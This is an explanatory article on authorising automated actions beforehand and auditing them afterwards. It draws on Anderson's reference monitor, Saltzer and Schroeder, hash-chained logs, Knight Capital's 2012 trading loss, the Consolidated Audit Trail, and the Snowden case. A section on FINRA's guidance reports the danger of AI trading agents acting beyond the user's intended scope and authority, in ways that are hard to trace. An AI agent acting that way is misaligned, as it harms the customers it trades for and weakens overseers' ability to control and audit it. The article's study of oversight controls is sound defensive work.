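# Authorising automated actions in advance and auditing them afterwards

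## Deciding before an action and recording it afterwards

Pre-execution authorisation means deciding, before an automated action takes effect, whether it may proceed. Auditing means keeping a record of actions so that someone can later establish what happened. Banks, hospitals and operating systems have long used the two together. Both matter more when software sends payments or places orders unattended, because a program can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

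The first control uses a gate, which checks every action before it happens and can block it. The second uses an audit log. Designers try to make the log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected but not prevented. A gate delays every action and stops only those its rules cover. Logging adds little delay, but any harm remains until someone reads the entry, and that person needs a reason to believe it.

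### One payment, five points

For example, a wholesaler might use accounts software that pays suppliers overnight. At 02:14 the software prepares a £950 payment to a paper merchant. The payment goes through five points.

1. Proposal. The software composes a request with a payee, an amount, an account and an invoice number. No money has moved, and anyone who can reach the request can still alter or drop it.
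2. Decision. The gate compares the request with its rules. Is the merchant on the list of approved payees? Does the amount match the invoice? The gate can allow the payment, refuse it, or hold it until a second person approves. A refusal here costs a delay and nothing else.
3. Record. The software writes an entry to the audit log with the request, the decision and the time. The entry does nothing to the payment. It determines what a reviewer will be able to find out.
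4. Effect. The bank moves the money. The wholesaler can now only ask for it back, and success depends on the merchant and on the merchant's bank.
5. Review. An accountant reads the log in the morning and compares it with the bank statement, which is an independent record because the wholesaler's software has no control over it. She can start a recovery, withdraw someone's access or tighten a rule for the next night. She may also affect payments that nobody has proposed yet, since a clerk who expects a review has a reason not to try anything.

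Points three and four, the payment and the log entry, can happen in either order. If the software pays first and crashes before it writes the entry, the log has no record of the payment, so careful designers make the software write the entry first. They then need a second entry for the outcome, because otherwise a crash after the first entry but before the payment would leave the log showing a payment that was never made.

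Logging a payment before making it does not authorise it. The software can write "about to pay £950" whether the payee is a paper merchant or a thief. Authorisation requires checking the payment against a rule and being able to refuse it. A designer can link the two controls by making the software wait for the log to confirm the entry, and cancel the payment if no confirmation arrives. Such a system fails closed, meaning that it does not pay when the log is unavailable, for example because a disk is full or a network link is down. It still does not check whether the payee is correct.

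### Authentication, authorisation, attestation, audit

Each of these terms concerns a different question about the £950. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines two of them in ways that are still useful. To authenticate is to verify the identity of the person or outside agent making a request. To authorise is to grant a principal access to certain information, where a principal is any entity that receives permissions and is therefore accountable. With payments, the grant covers an action as well as information, but the same idea applies.

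A thief with the clerk's password passes authentication. He can then do whatever the clerk is authorised to do, because the authorisation check cannot distinguish between them. Attestation is signed evidence of which software a computer is running and in what state. It would expose a doctored copy of the accounts program, but not a false invoice entered into a genuine copy. An audit comes last and can catch failures of authentication, authorisation and attestation, if the record survived and somebody reads it.

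Saltzer and Schroeder also define a "prescript", a term that has since dropped out of use, as a rule that a user must follow before access, such as stating a reason. It discourages abuse by leaving room for human judgement about whether the access is needed. Many of the approval prompts in current software are prescripts in this sense. They stop honest mistakes more reliably than deliberate abuse.

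### What a gate has to satisfy

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set the standard test for a gate. Anderson wrote it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The usual defence at the time was a barrier around the machine and its users. Anderson's panel instead assumed that a malicious user already had legitimate access and could write programs, and concluded that the defence had to sit inside the process that runs those programs.

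His answer was the reference monitor. Every time a program refers to data, to a device or to another program, the monitor checks the reference against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

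- It must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can rewrite has no value.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and nobody has a basis for certifying the system.

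Anderson then applied the test to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself was treated as the checking mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had also already broken into it, which showed that it could not protect itself.

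The wholesaler's gate can fail in the same ways. Managers can bypass it if they can also pay through the bank's website. It is open to tampering if the accounts software can add names to the list of approved payees. And if people have been adding exceptions to it for ten years, it may be too large for anyone to say what it will allow.

Anderson stated that the reference monitor concept assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, that the machine and its communications are physically secure, and that the hardware works. He also warned of trap doors, hidden ways around the checks that a programmer might plant while building or maintaining the system. The monitor checks whether a user may make a given kind of request, but not whether the particular request is sensible, so even a correct monitor will let an authorised clerk make a foolish payment.

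Saltzer and Schroeder turned the first requirement into a general principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces their list of eight principles to five that Saltzer had drawn a year earlier from Multics, an early multi-user system. Complete mediation applies during normal running and also during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people are most tempted to bypass a gate. It also calls for caution about reusing earlier decisions. If the gate approved the paper merchant on Monday and reuses that answer to save time, removing the merchant from the list on Tuesday has no effect until something clears the stored answer.

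Another of the eight principles is that a gate should refuse by default and list what it permits. A mistake then usually blocks something legitimate, and the person affected complains at once. If the gate instead lists only what it forbids, a mistake lets something through, and normal use may never reveal it.

### Recording in place of prevention

Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliably recording an action could replace a check beforehand, an idea they discussed under the name compromise recording. Their physical example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will see the damage. Knowing about the theft can be enough. For example, a commander who learns that the enemy has read his plan can make the stolen copy worthless by drawing up another.

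They doubted that this would work in computers and reported that designers rarely relied on it. A break-in to a computer usually leaves only logical damage, which a clever attacker can repair, along with any internal record of the tampering. Many systems of the day stored the date and time each file was last used, but an intruder with enough control to read a forbidden file could often set the date back as well.

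This objection applies to records that the attacker can alter. It is weaker if the entries are stored where the attacker cannot write, or if cryptography exposes changes to them. But even a perfect log can substitute for prevention only when the problem is discovered in time and can be remedied. The commander can write a new plan if he finds out in time, but the wholesaler may not get the £950 back.

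Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argued the opposite case, concentrating on the remedy. In his view, security designers weigh the risk of granting access but forget the risk of refusing it. Zurko, in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*, reports an example from Povey's workshop talk on what he called optimistic security. A storm has cut the only bridge to a hospital, and the night staff need information that they cannot normally access. No designer could have written a rule for the loss of the bridge, so the system refuses and the patient dies.

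Povey divides actions into legitimate, dangerous and questionable. A conventional system treats questionable actions as dangerous, while an optimistic system allows them, logs them, and lets an administrator undo any that turn out to be wrong. He built a prototype called tudo for the Solaris operating system. When a user opens a file to change it, tudo first copies the file to a protected area, and at the end of the session it stores what is needed to restore the old version.

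The scheme contains more prior control than the word "optimistic" suggests. Dangerous actions stay forbidden, users must authenticate, and an administrator must authorise them for each procedure. Under Povey's rules, someone must also certify in advance that every permitted procedure has a compensating one that returns the data to a valid state. This certification checks whether an action can be reversed, while a conventional gate checks whether it is right. A separate rule requires logging, and the log must only grow. When the protected area fills past a set level, tudo aborts the session and rolls back its changes, so that nobody can avoid being logged by filling the disk. Only clean-up tasks that an administrator has marked beforehand may continue.

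Povey describes limits to rollback. If a user loosens the permissions on the system's password file and later claims it was an accident, the administrator can restore them but can never be sure what the user did in the meantime. The prototype also could not undo messages already sent over a network. Povey preferred prevention for accounting and finance, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience, and thought the technique better suited to collaborative, urgent work such as health care. Zurko adds from the workshop that the technique assumes a large population of benign, cooperating users, without whom the administrator would spend all day undoing damage.

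Later work has mostly looked for a middle course. In *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, Peisert and Bishop (2010) write that too little access is in effect a denial of service to people trying to do their jobs, while too much invites breaches. They build on "break-the-glass" schemes, which let a user override a refusal in an emergency. For the cases that follow, the useful question from this dispute is what it takes to reverse an action and who has to cooperate.

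### Hashes, keys and a chain of three entries

Cryptography deals with the other half of Saltzer and Schroeder's objection, the attacker who tidies up the record. It does so with three tools.

A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can find two different inputs that share one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different values. A matching fingerprint shows that the data have not changed since someone took the fingerprint, but not who wrote them, because anyone can compute a hash.

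A message authentication code, or MAC, is a fingerprint computed from the data and a secret key. Only someone who holds the key can produce or check one. If the wholesaler and its bank share a key, the bank can tell that a payment order came from the wholesaler, but it cannot prove this to a court, because it could have made the code itself.

A digital signature removes that difficulty by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and everyone else can use the public key to check signatures but not to make them. A bank can therefore issue a signed receipt for the £950 stating that it carried out this particular request, and any third party can verify the receipt.

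A hash chain applies the first tool to a log. Each new fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint. A toy function, which nobody should use in practice, shows the arithmetic. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the payment amount, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the chain starts from 0 and logs payments of £120, £950 and £75, the first fingerprint is the remainder of 120, which is 23. The second comes from 31 × 23 + 950 = 1663, which leaves 14. The third comes from 31 × 14 + 75 = 509, which leaves 24.

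Now suppose the invoice was for only £450. A clerk has overpaid the merchant, the two have shared the excess, and the clerk changes the second entry to hide the overpayment.

| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Amount after the edit | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 23 | 120 | 23 |
| 2 | 950 | 14 | 450 | 96 |
| 3 | 75 | 24 | 75 | 44 |

If the clerk changes the amount but leaves the stored fingerprints alone, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 96 where the log contains 14. If he also replaces the second fingerprint, the mismatch moves to the third entry. He can replace that fingerprint too, and then the whole file is consistent. The auditor can detect the edit only if she has a copy of the original third fingerprint, 24, that the clerk cannot reach. Such a copy is called a checkpoint, which is a signed summary of the log's length and contents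 that another party holds.

The toy function also shows why the quality of the hash matters. An entry of £465 gives 31 × 23 + 465 = 1178, which again leaves a remainder of 14. A clerk could therefore change only the amount, to £465, and no checkpoint would reveal it. With SHA-256, he would have no practical way to find such a substitute.

A MAC on each entry prevents a clerk without the key from altering the log undetected, but not an intruder who controls the machine where the key is stored. Some logs therefore replace the key after each use and destroy the old one. Removing entries from the end of a log still leaves a valid chain, so a checkpoint must state how many entries there were. To check one entry in a simple chain, an auditor must hash every entry between it and the checkpoint. Tree-shaped structures called Merkle trees reduce this work.

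The chain does not ensure that an entry was true when it was written. If the accounts software pays £950 but records £450, the chain will preserve the false figure. If the software records nothing, the log lacks completeness, which means having an entry for every relevant action. Comparing the log with the bank statement would reveal both faults, which the chain alone cannot do.

### Four measures

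The same four measures apply to every case from here on. The first is delay, the time a control adds before an action takes effect. A rule that software can evaluate may add a few milliseconds. A second approver who is asleep at 02:14 adds six hours. A log adds almost no delay, so the comparable measure for a log is the time until someone discovers the problem.

Verification burden is the work of checking decisions, logs or attestations, and it matters who does it. The wholesaler's accountant can quickly read forty payments. If there are forty thousand, she will check a sample or write a program to read them, and someone must then check the program.

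The third measure is resistance to insiders, meaning people or programs that misuse their legitimate access. A password does not stop a clerk who misuses his own account. The classic response is dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action before it can proceed. Saltzer and Schroeder explain in their principle of separation of privilege that once two keys exist, the designer can give them to different people or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Dual authorisation gives no protection if both approvers collude, and little if the second approves whatever appears on the screen.

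Accreditation is an official decision that a system may be used, based on evidence about its controls. Anderson asked for a proof that the design was secure and a demonstration that the finished system matched the design. He gave little weight to hired attackers who found nothing, because their failure doesn't show whether the system is secure. The Air Force could not certify shared machines, so it ran separate computers for separate work and cleared all of a system's users to the level of its most secret file. Anderson estimated that his programme might cut the cost of operating the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent.

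## Stock orders after Knight Capital

US law requires stockbrokers to use both advance checks and audit records. The Market Access Rule requires a broker to check orders before they reach an exchange, and a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail records what happens to them. On 1 August 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital Americas lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading, because one of its systems could send out orders without adequate checks.

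### What a broker must check

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that also matches buyers with sellers. It also covers brokers that let customers send orders through their connection. The customer then decides what to trade, but the order can arrive under the broker's identification, and the broker is responsible for it.

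The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case against Knight, summarises the checks. A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and block any order that would take the total past either limit. It must block orders whose price or size is out of range, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. It must also have controls to ensure that trades comply with the applicable regulations. For example, before selling shares it does not own (short selling), a broker must borrow them or have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow them in time for delivery.

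The broker must keep these checks under its own control, with an exception in SEC staff guidance described by the National Law Review. A broker may assign specific regulatory checks by contract to a client that is itself a broker, but only if the client is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. Without the ban on trading for its own account, a client could control the checks on its own trades.

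The firm largely accredits its own controls. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### One server out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. A Knight router called SMARS received "parent" orders from the rest of the firm's software, split them into smaller "child" orders, and sent those to venues where shares were available.

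The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the program, so Power Peg would no longer have stopped when the order was complete. Knight did not test the function again after the change.

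Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff while SMARS was processing a separate batch of orders for trading before the market opened. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, when the losses began. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody had the job of checking them.

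When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. SMARS sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders, resulting in 4 million trades for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's software had detected that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

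Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. Trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in another 74.

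Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. This account of the morning comes from the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

### Checks in the wrong place

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for executing orders internally, but all these checks came before SMARS, where the fault was. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so the checks had nothing to catch. In Anderson's terms, Knight did not always invoke the monitor, because SMARS created new orders after the checks. As a simple example of a missing control, the SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

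Knight also limited the price of parent orders, and therefore of their child orders, to within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market. The limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including these 212. It would have done little anyway to stop an order from being repeated thousands of times at an ordinary price.

An enforced limit on position size might have contained the loss. Trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled parent order went into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit that no software enforced. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 2,700 seconds, or about $2.5 million per second, so at that pace an enforced limit would have stopped the orders within about a second. If a $2 million position had lost money in the same proportion as the real one, Knight would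 have lost about $140,000. These estimates assume a steady pace and leave out orders already on their way to the exchanges, which Knight's position limits did not count either.

Knight instead had a monitoring tool called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account at the opening. But PMON raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from and did not know what to switch off.

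Knight had approved its controls without finding these problems. In 2011 its compliance, business and technology staff concluded that the firm satisfied the new rule, after an assessment that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS, the firm's order router, malfunctioned. That October a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could make similar errors. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than certifying that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error, and all nine signatories had relied on the firm's earlier reviews.

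The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. This check would have been dual authorisation for a software change, and it would have taken some of one colleague's time once, without delaying any orders.

### Seconds against minutes

Dividing Knight's $460 million loss by 2,700 seconds gives about $170,000 per second. This is only an average, because Knight realised the final loss on the positions it had built up, but it is enough to compare the speed of a gate with that of a person.

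At Knight's average rate of loss, an automated check that took one millisecond would have allowed a loss of $170. A person who saw the positions at the opening and disconnected the router within one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million. Knight's staff took 45 minutes. The millisecond is an assumption, but even a check that took a full second would have been 2,700 times faster than the staff's response.

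People could not have approved each order, because reviewing 4 million trades at one minute each would take one person more than 66,000 hours. People can approve the limits, the software that enforces them and the occasional order that exceeds them. The check on ordinary orders has to be automatic, and it delays every good order as well, which matters to firms that compete on speed.

### A record of the whole market

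The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) exists to establish afterwards what happened. The SEC ordered it after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share indices temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

Brokers and exchanges report each time they create, receive, change, cancel or execute an order, or send it to another firm. Rule 613, which the SEC adopted in 2012, requires these reports by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day. The CAT's operator links the reports into a single history. Firms must also synchronise their clocks so that investigators can tell which of two firms acted first.

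These histories can expose conduct that no check on a single order would catch. CNA reports that the SEC has cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. Front-running means trading ahead of a client's large order to profit from the price change the order will cause. Each trade can look normal in size and price, so detecting the offence requires comparing the timing of orders across accounts.

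The CAT is also harder to falsify than one firm's own log. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it, so an omission by one should leave an unmatched report from the other. But the CAT's completeness still depends on thousands of routine reports, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, still finds incomplete, inaccurate and late ones, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*.

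The system has cost far more than planned. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* gives a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year, a 2025 budget of more than $248 million, and a 2026 budget of about $156 million. Spread over the market, the cost per trade is tiny. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Miami International Securities Exchange, LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) proposes charging brokers $0.000001 per share from May to December 2026. At that rate, recording Knight's side of the trades in its 397 million shares would have cost about $400. The fee excludes what each firm spends on preparing and correcting its own reports.

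Part of the recent saving came from recording less. Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026) lists changes the SEC approved on 27 March 2026. The operators may delete data older than three years, relax some processing deadlines, and stop building interim histories unless a regulator asks for them. Exchanges may stop reporting messages they reject. This change removes evidence of failed attempts, which can matter to an investigator as much as completed trades. The CAT has also stopped collecting customers' personal information in response to privacy complaints, though it still uses anonymised customer identifiers.

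The legal position of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) remained unsettled through 2026. On 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 order on who should pay for the system, but left the system intact, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) explains. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the order's main defect was a provision that let exchanges pass their costs to brokers without enough justification. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year interim model that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged this order in the same court. The securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, supported the challenge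 and a request to suspend the order in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) also supported the challengers.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the 29 exchanges and associations that jointly own it. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC would repeal Rule 613, adopt a new Rule 17a-26, and have brokers and exchanges send substantially the same data as now to the SEC or a contractor. Congress would fund the system, although the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which are likely to pass them on. The exchanges would no longer run a log that covers their own conduct.

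Current reporting continues in the meantime. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Grygo, writing in the trade publication FTF News about an August letter from the SEC's chairman, reports that the transition will probably not be complete until late 2027.

### When a gate pays for itself

A gate costs something on every action, while its benefit comes only from the rare harmful one. Six quantities determine whether it is worth having:

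- c is the cost of one check.
- p is the share of actions that are harmful.
- f is the share of good actions that the gate wrongly stops.
- b is the cost of one wrong stop.
- d is the share of harmful actions that the gate catches.
- L is the loss from a harmful action that later review cannot recover.

Without a gate, the average loss per action is pL. With one, the firm pays c every time. A share 1 − p of actions are good, and the gate wrongly stops a fraction f of them at a cost of b each, which adds (1 − p)fb. The gate also misses a fraction 1 − d of the harmful actions, which leaves a loss of p(1 − d)L. The gate pays when its total is the smaller:

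c + (1 − p)fb + p(1 − d)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives:

c + (1 − p)fb < pdL

Suppose a check costs $0.0001, the same as a broker would pay under the proposed CAT fee to record a trade of 100 shares. Suppose also that one action in a million is harmful, and that the gate catches 90 percent of harmful actions but wrongly stops one good action in 10,000, at a cost of $1 each. Wrongful stops then add almost exactly $0.0001 per action on average, bringing the total cost of the gate to $0.0002 per action. The probability that an action is both harmful and caught, pd, is 0.0000009. Dividing the cost by this probability gives a threshold of about $222, so the gate saves money if a harmful action costs more than that after any recovery.

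Half of the threshold comes from wrong stops, so it would still be $111 if the check were free. It would rise to about $1,222 if the gate wrongly stopped one good action in 1,000. With a human check that costs $1 per action, a harmful action would have to cost over $1.1 million to justify the gate. Better review lowers L, and so weakens the case for a gate, if someone can recover the money.

The formula can mislead in a case like Knight's because it treats harmful actions as separate accidents, and Knight's were one accident repeated 4 million times. Dividing the $460 million loss by 4 million executions gives $115 per execution, which is below the $222 at which the gate starts to save more than it costs. But a gate that detects the repetition early prevents nearly all the later losses, so it makes more sense to count the whole run as one harmful event with an L of $460 million. With the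 other numbers unchanged, the gate then saves more than it costs if such a run begins more than once in about 2 trillion orders. A firm that sent a billion orders every trading day would need about eight years to send that many.

The same reasoning applies to the installation that went wrong. A $100 review by a second technician would pay for itself if it prevented one Knight-sized loss in every 4.6 million installations.

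If the firm counts only its own losses, the formula also leaves out losses to other people. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 percent, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. A broker that considered only its own money would buy too little protection, which is a reason to require protection by law. The value of b is also not always $1, because a gate that blocks a firm's orders during a market fall may prevent it from selling shares that are losing value. The values of p and d change when the danger is a thief, who can learn the size limit and send several smaller orders.

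### What FINRA asks about AI agents

Ruppert, who heads regulatory operations at FINRA, describes AI agents as systems that plan, decide and act without predefined rules. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's article, lists trade execution agents among the types that brokerage firms are beginning to explore. These agents analyse the market, generate a trading strategy and carry out the trades, with varying amounts of human oversight.

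FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a new section on generative AI, which FINRA also published separately as *GenAI*. The section imposes no new duties. Existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, including the rule that a firm must have a supervisory system suited to its business. For agents, FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor the systems and data an agent can reach, where to require human oversight, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI more broadly, FINRA suggests that firms could store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when.

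This is much less specific than the Market Access Rule, which still applies when an agent's order goes to an exchange through a broker. A capital limit works the same way whether a person, an old router or an AI agent produced the order, but it does not reveal whether the customer wanted the trade. An agent told to invest cautiously could buy a modest quantity of a risky share at the market price and pass every check on price, size and credit. FINRA lists this danger as agents acting beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". It also warns that multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace. The CAT would show when the order went out and where it went, but an investigator would need the firm's own logs to find out why the agent placed it.

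Ruppert also lists agents that write, test and debug software and manage the infrastructure it runs on. Knight's losses began with that kind of work, so a brokerage that uses such agents needs to check what they install as well as the orders its systems send.

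## Insiders and stolen credentials at the NSA and Bangladesh Bank

Knight Capital lost money by accident. In two other failures, people deliberately used access that the systems treated as valid. In 2012 and 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States, copied about 1.5 million classified documents. In February 2016 thieves used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank to order payments of $951 million from its account in New York.

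Snowden was an insider with access the NSA had given him. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank were outsiders, but once they had valid credentials, the payment system could not distinguish them from the bank's staff.

### What an administrator could reach

Snowden moved to the NSA's Hawaii site in March 2012 as a systems administrator employed by Dell. Administrators need wide access to maintain the computers other people use. His work included moving large numbers of files between servers, according to a declassified House Intelligence Committee review that Atkinson (2016) posted in *Congressional Snowden Report*.

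According to the review, Snowden began downloading documents in bulk on 12 July 2012, using tools that the NSA kept on its network for administrators. He then used his administrator's rights to search other employees' personal network drives. When those rights were not enough, he asked several colleagues for their credentials. One of them later lost his security clearance and resigned.

The committee did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics have denied the review's conclusions. But the review's description of his duties matches what NSA officials told journalists in 2013.

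The NSA had chances to notice the copying. A fellow administrator saw that Snowden's drive held far more data than most and asked him why. Snowden replied that he was downloading software updates, which was part of his job. The transfers set off no alerts for abnormal traffic because his job involved large transfers. Lonny Anderson, then the NSA's chief technology officer, said in NPR's *Officials* (2013), "He was observed [moving documents], but it was his job."

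Anderson later added in SBS's *Comment* that Snowden got "the lion's share" of the material through his top-secret clearance, not through his administrator's rights. Thousands of NSA staff had the same clearance. If Anderson is right, tighter rules for administrators would have left most of the documents open to many other people. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which gives users only the access their job requires, would have addressed this wide access more directly.

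### What the logs could establish

The NSA's network recorded every action on an ordinary desktop computer, and its audit controls would have alerted security staff to an attempt to remove data. The House review states that Snowden knew this. In August 2012 he asked for a different kind of workstation, a computer used only to run a virtual desktop on a server. Many people at the site had one, so he needed no special approval. This setup created a security gap that he used to take documents out. The published review omits the details but states that there was no evidence the NSA knew of the gap.

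The gap was a failure of completeness, which a hash chain cannot repair.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of what the remaining records showed. In August 2013, government officials told the Associated Press that Snowden had hampered the investigation by deleting or bypassing logs (*Snowden Employed Sophisticated Techniques to Cover His Digital Trail*, 2013). A month later, Anderson told NPR that the agency had "an extremely good idea" of exactly which data he had reached and how. In December, WGBH (2013) relayed a *New York Times* report that investigators might never know everything he had taken. According to the same report, quoted in NDTV's *US May Never Know Extent of Snowden's Intel Leaks*, the Hawaii site lacked the up-to-date monitoring software used at other NSA sites.

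The conflict may arise partly because an agency can know which files an account opened without knowing which of them someone removed. That would not explain the disagreement over whether Snowden deleted any logs, and the public evidence does not settle that question.

The *Times* also reported that Snowden had logged in with other people's passwords. A log entry made that way implicates the account's owner instead of the person who used it. An investigator would need other evidence, such as building entry records or the computer's location, to find out who was at the keyboard.

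The figure of 1.5 million documents came from later government reviews, and investigators had to infer some of what Snowden took. One category in the intelligence agencies' damage assessment, for example, includes both documents that the press published and documents that he would have collected, based on forensic analysis. The total leaves out 374,000 blank documents he downloaded from an Army message system. By August 2016 news organisations had published or referred to less than 0.1% of the total, or fewer than 1,500 documents. The NSA could not tell from its logs who held copies of the rest.

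### Copies cannot be called back

Povey's optimistic scheme would not work for secrets, because nothing can undo a disclosure. An investigator who recovers a stolen drive cannot know whether someone has already copied it, and cannot make people forget what they have read. This is true whether or not the disclosures served the public.

An agency can still reduce the damage by replacing what has leaked, as Saltzer and Schroeder's commander could replace a leaked plan, but the NSA had far more to replace. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents to find out what an adversary might have learned. The House committee estimated that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on repairing the damage by 2016, and expected the total to reach billions.

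Early discovery would have helped, because Snowden took documents over many months. In March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, where he had access to more documents. His new desk did not have the kind of workstation he needed, so he returned after hours to his old desk, a twenty-minute drive away. The review found that his new job gave him no reason to go there.

Booz Allen began looking for him on 3 June 2013, when he did not return from leave. It reported him to the NSA on 5 June, the day the *Guardian* published its first article based on the documents. This was 328 days after the first bulk download. Copying removed nothing from the NSA's servers, so nobody could have discovered it by noticing a missing file.

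### The two-person rule and the audit that followed

The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House committee on 18 June 2013 that the agency had about 1,000 systems administrators, most of them contractors (The Washington Times, 2013). Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reported that he was considering a rule requiring two people with comparable authority and experience to be present before anyone could access highly sensitive data, even for maintenance.

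The NSA adopted a version of this rule, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and only a team of two could enter the locked server rooms. Alexander warned that the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. The NSA also restricted the ports for portable drives and placed them in areas under two-person control.

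The NSA had drawn up 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives, and in June 2015 it told Congress that 34 were complete. In 2016 the Defense Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, examined seven that the auditors considered higher-risk (*NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*).

| Initiative | Finding in August 2016 |
|---|---|
| Create a tiered system of administrators' rights | Implemented |
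| Count the administrators and remove rights they did not need | Implemented |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Monitor privileged users with automated tools | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of people authorised to move data on portable media | Not effectively implemented |

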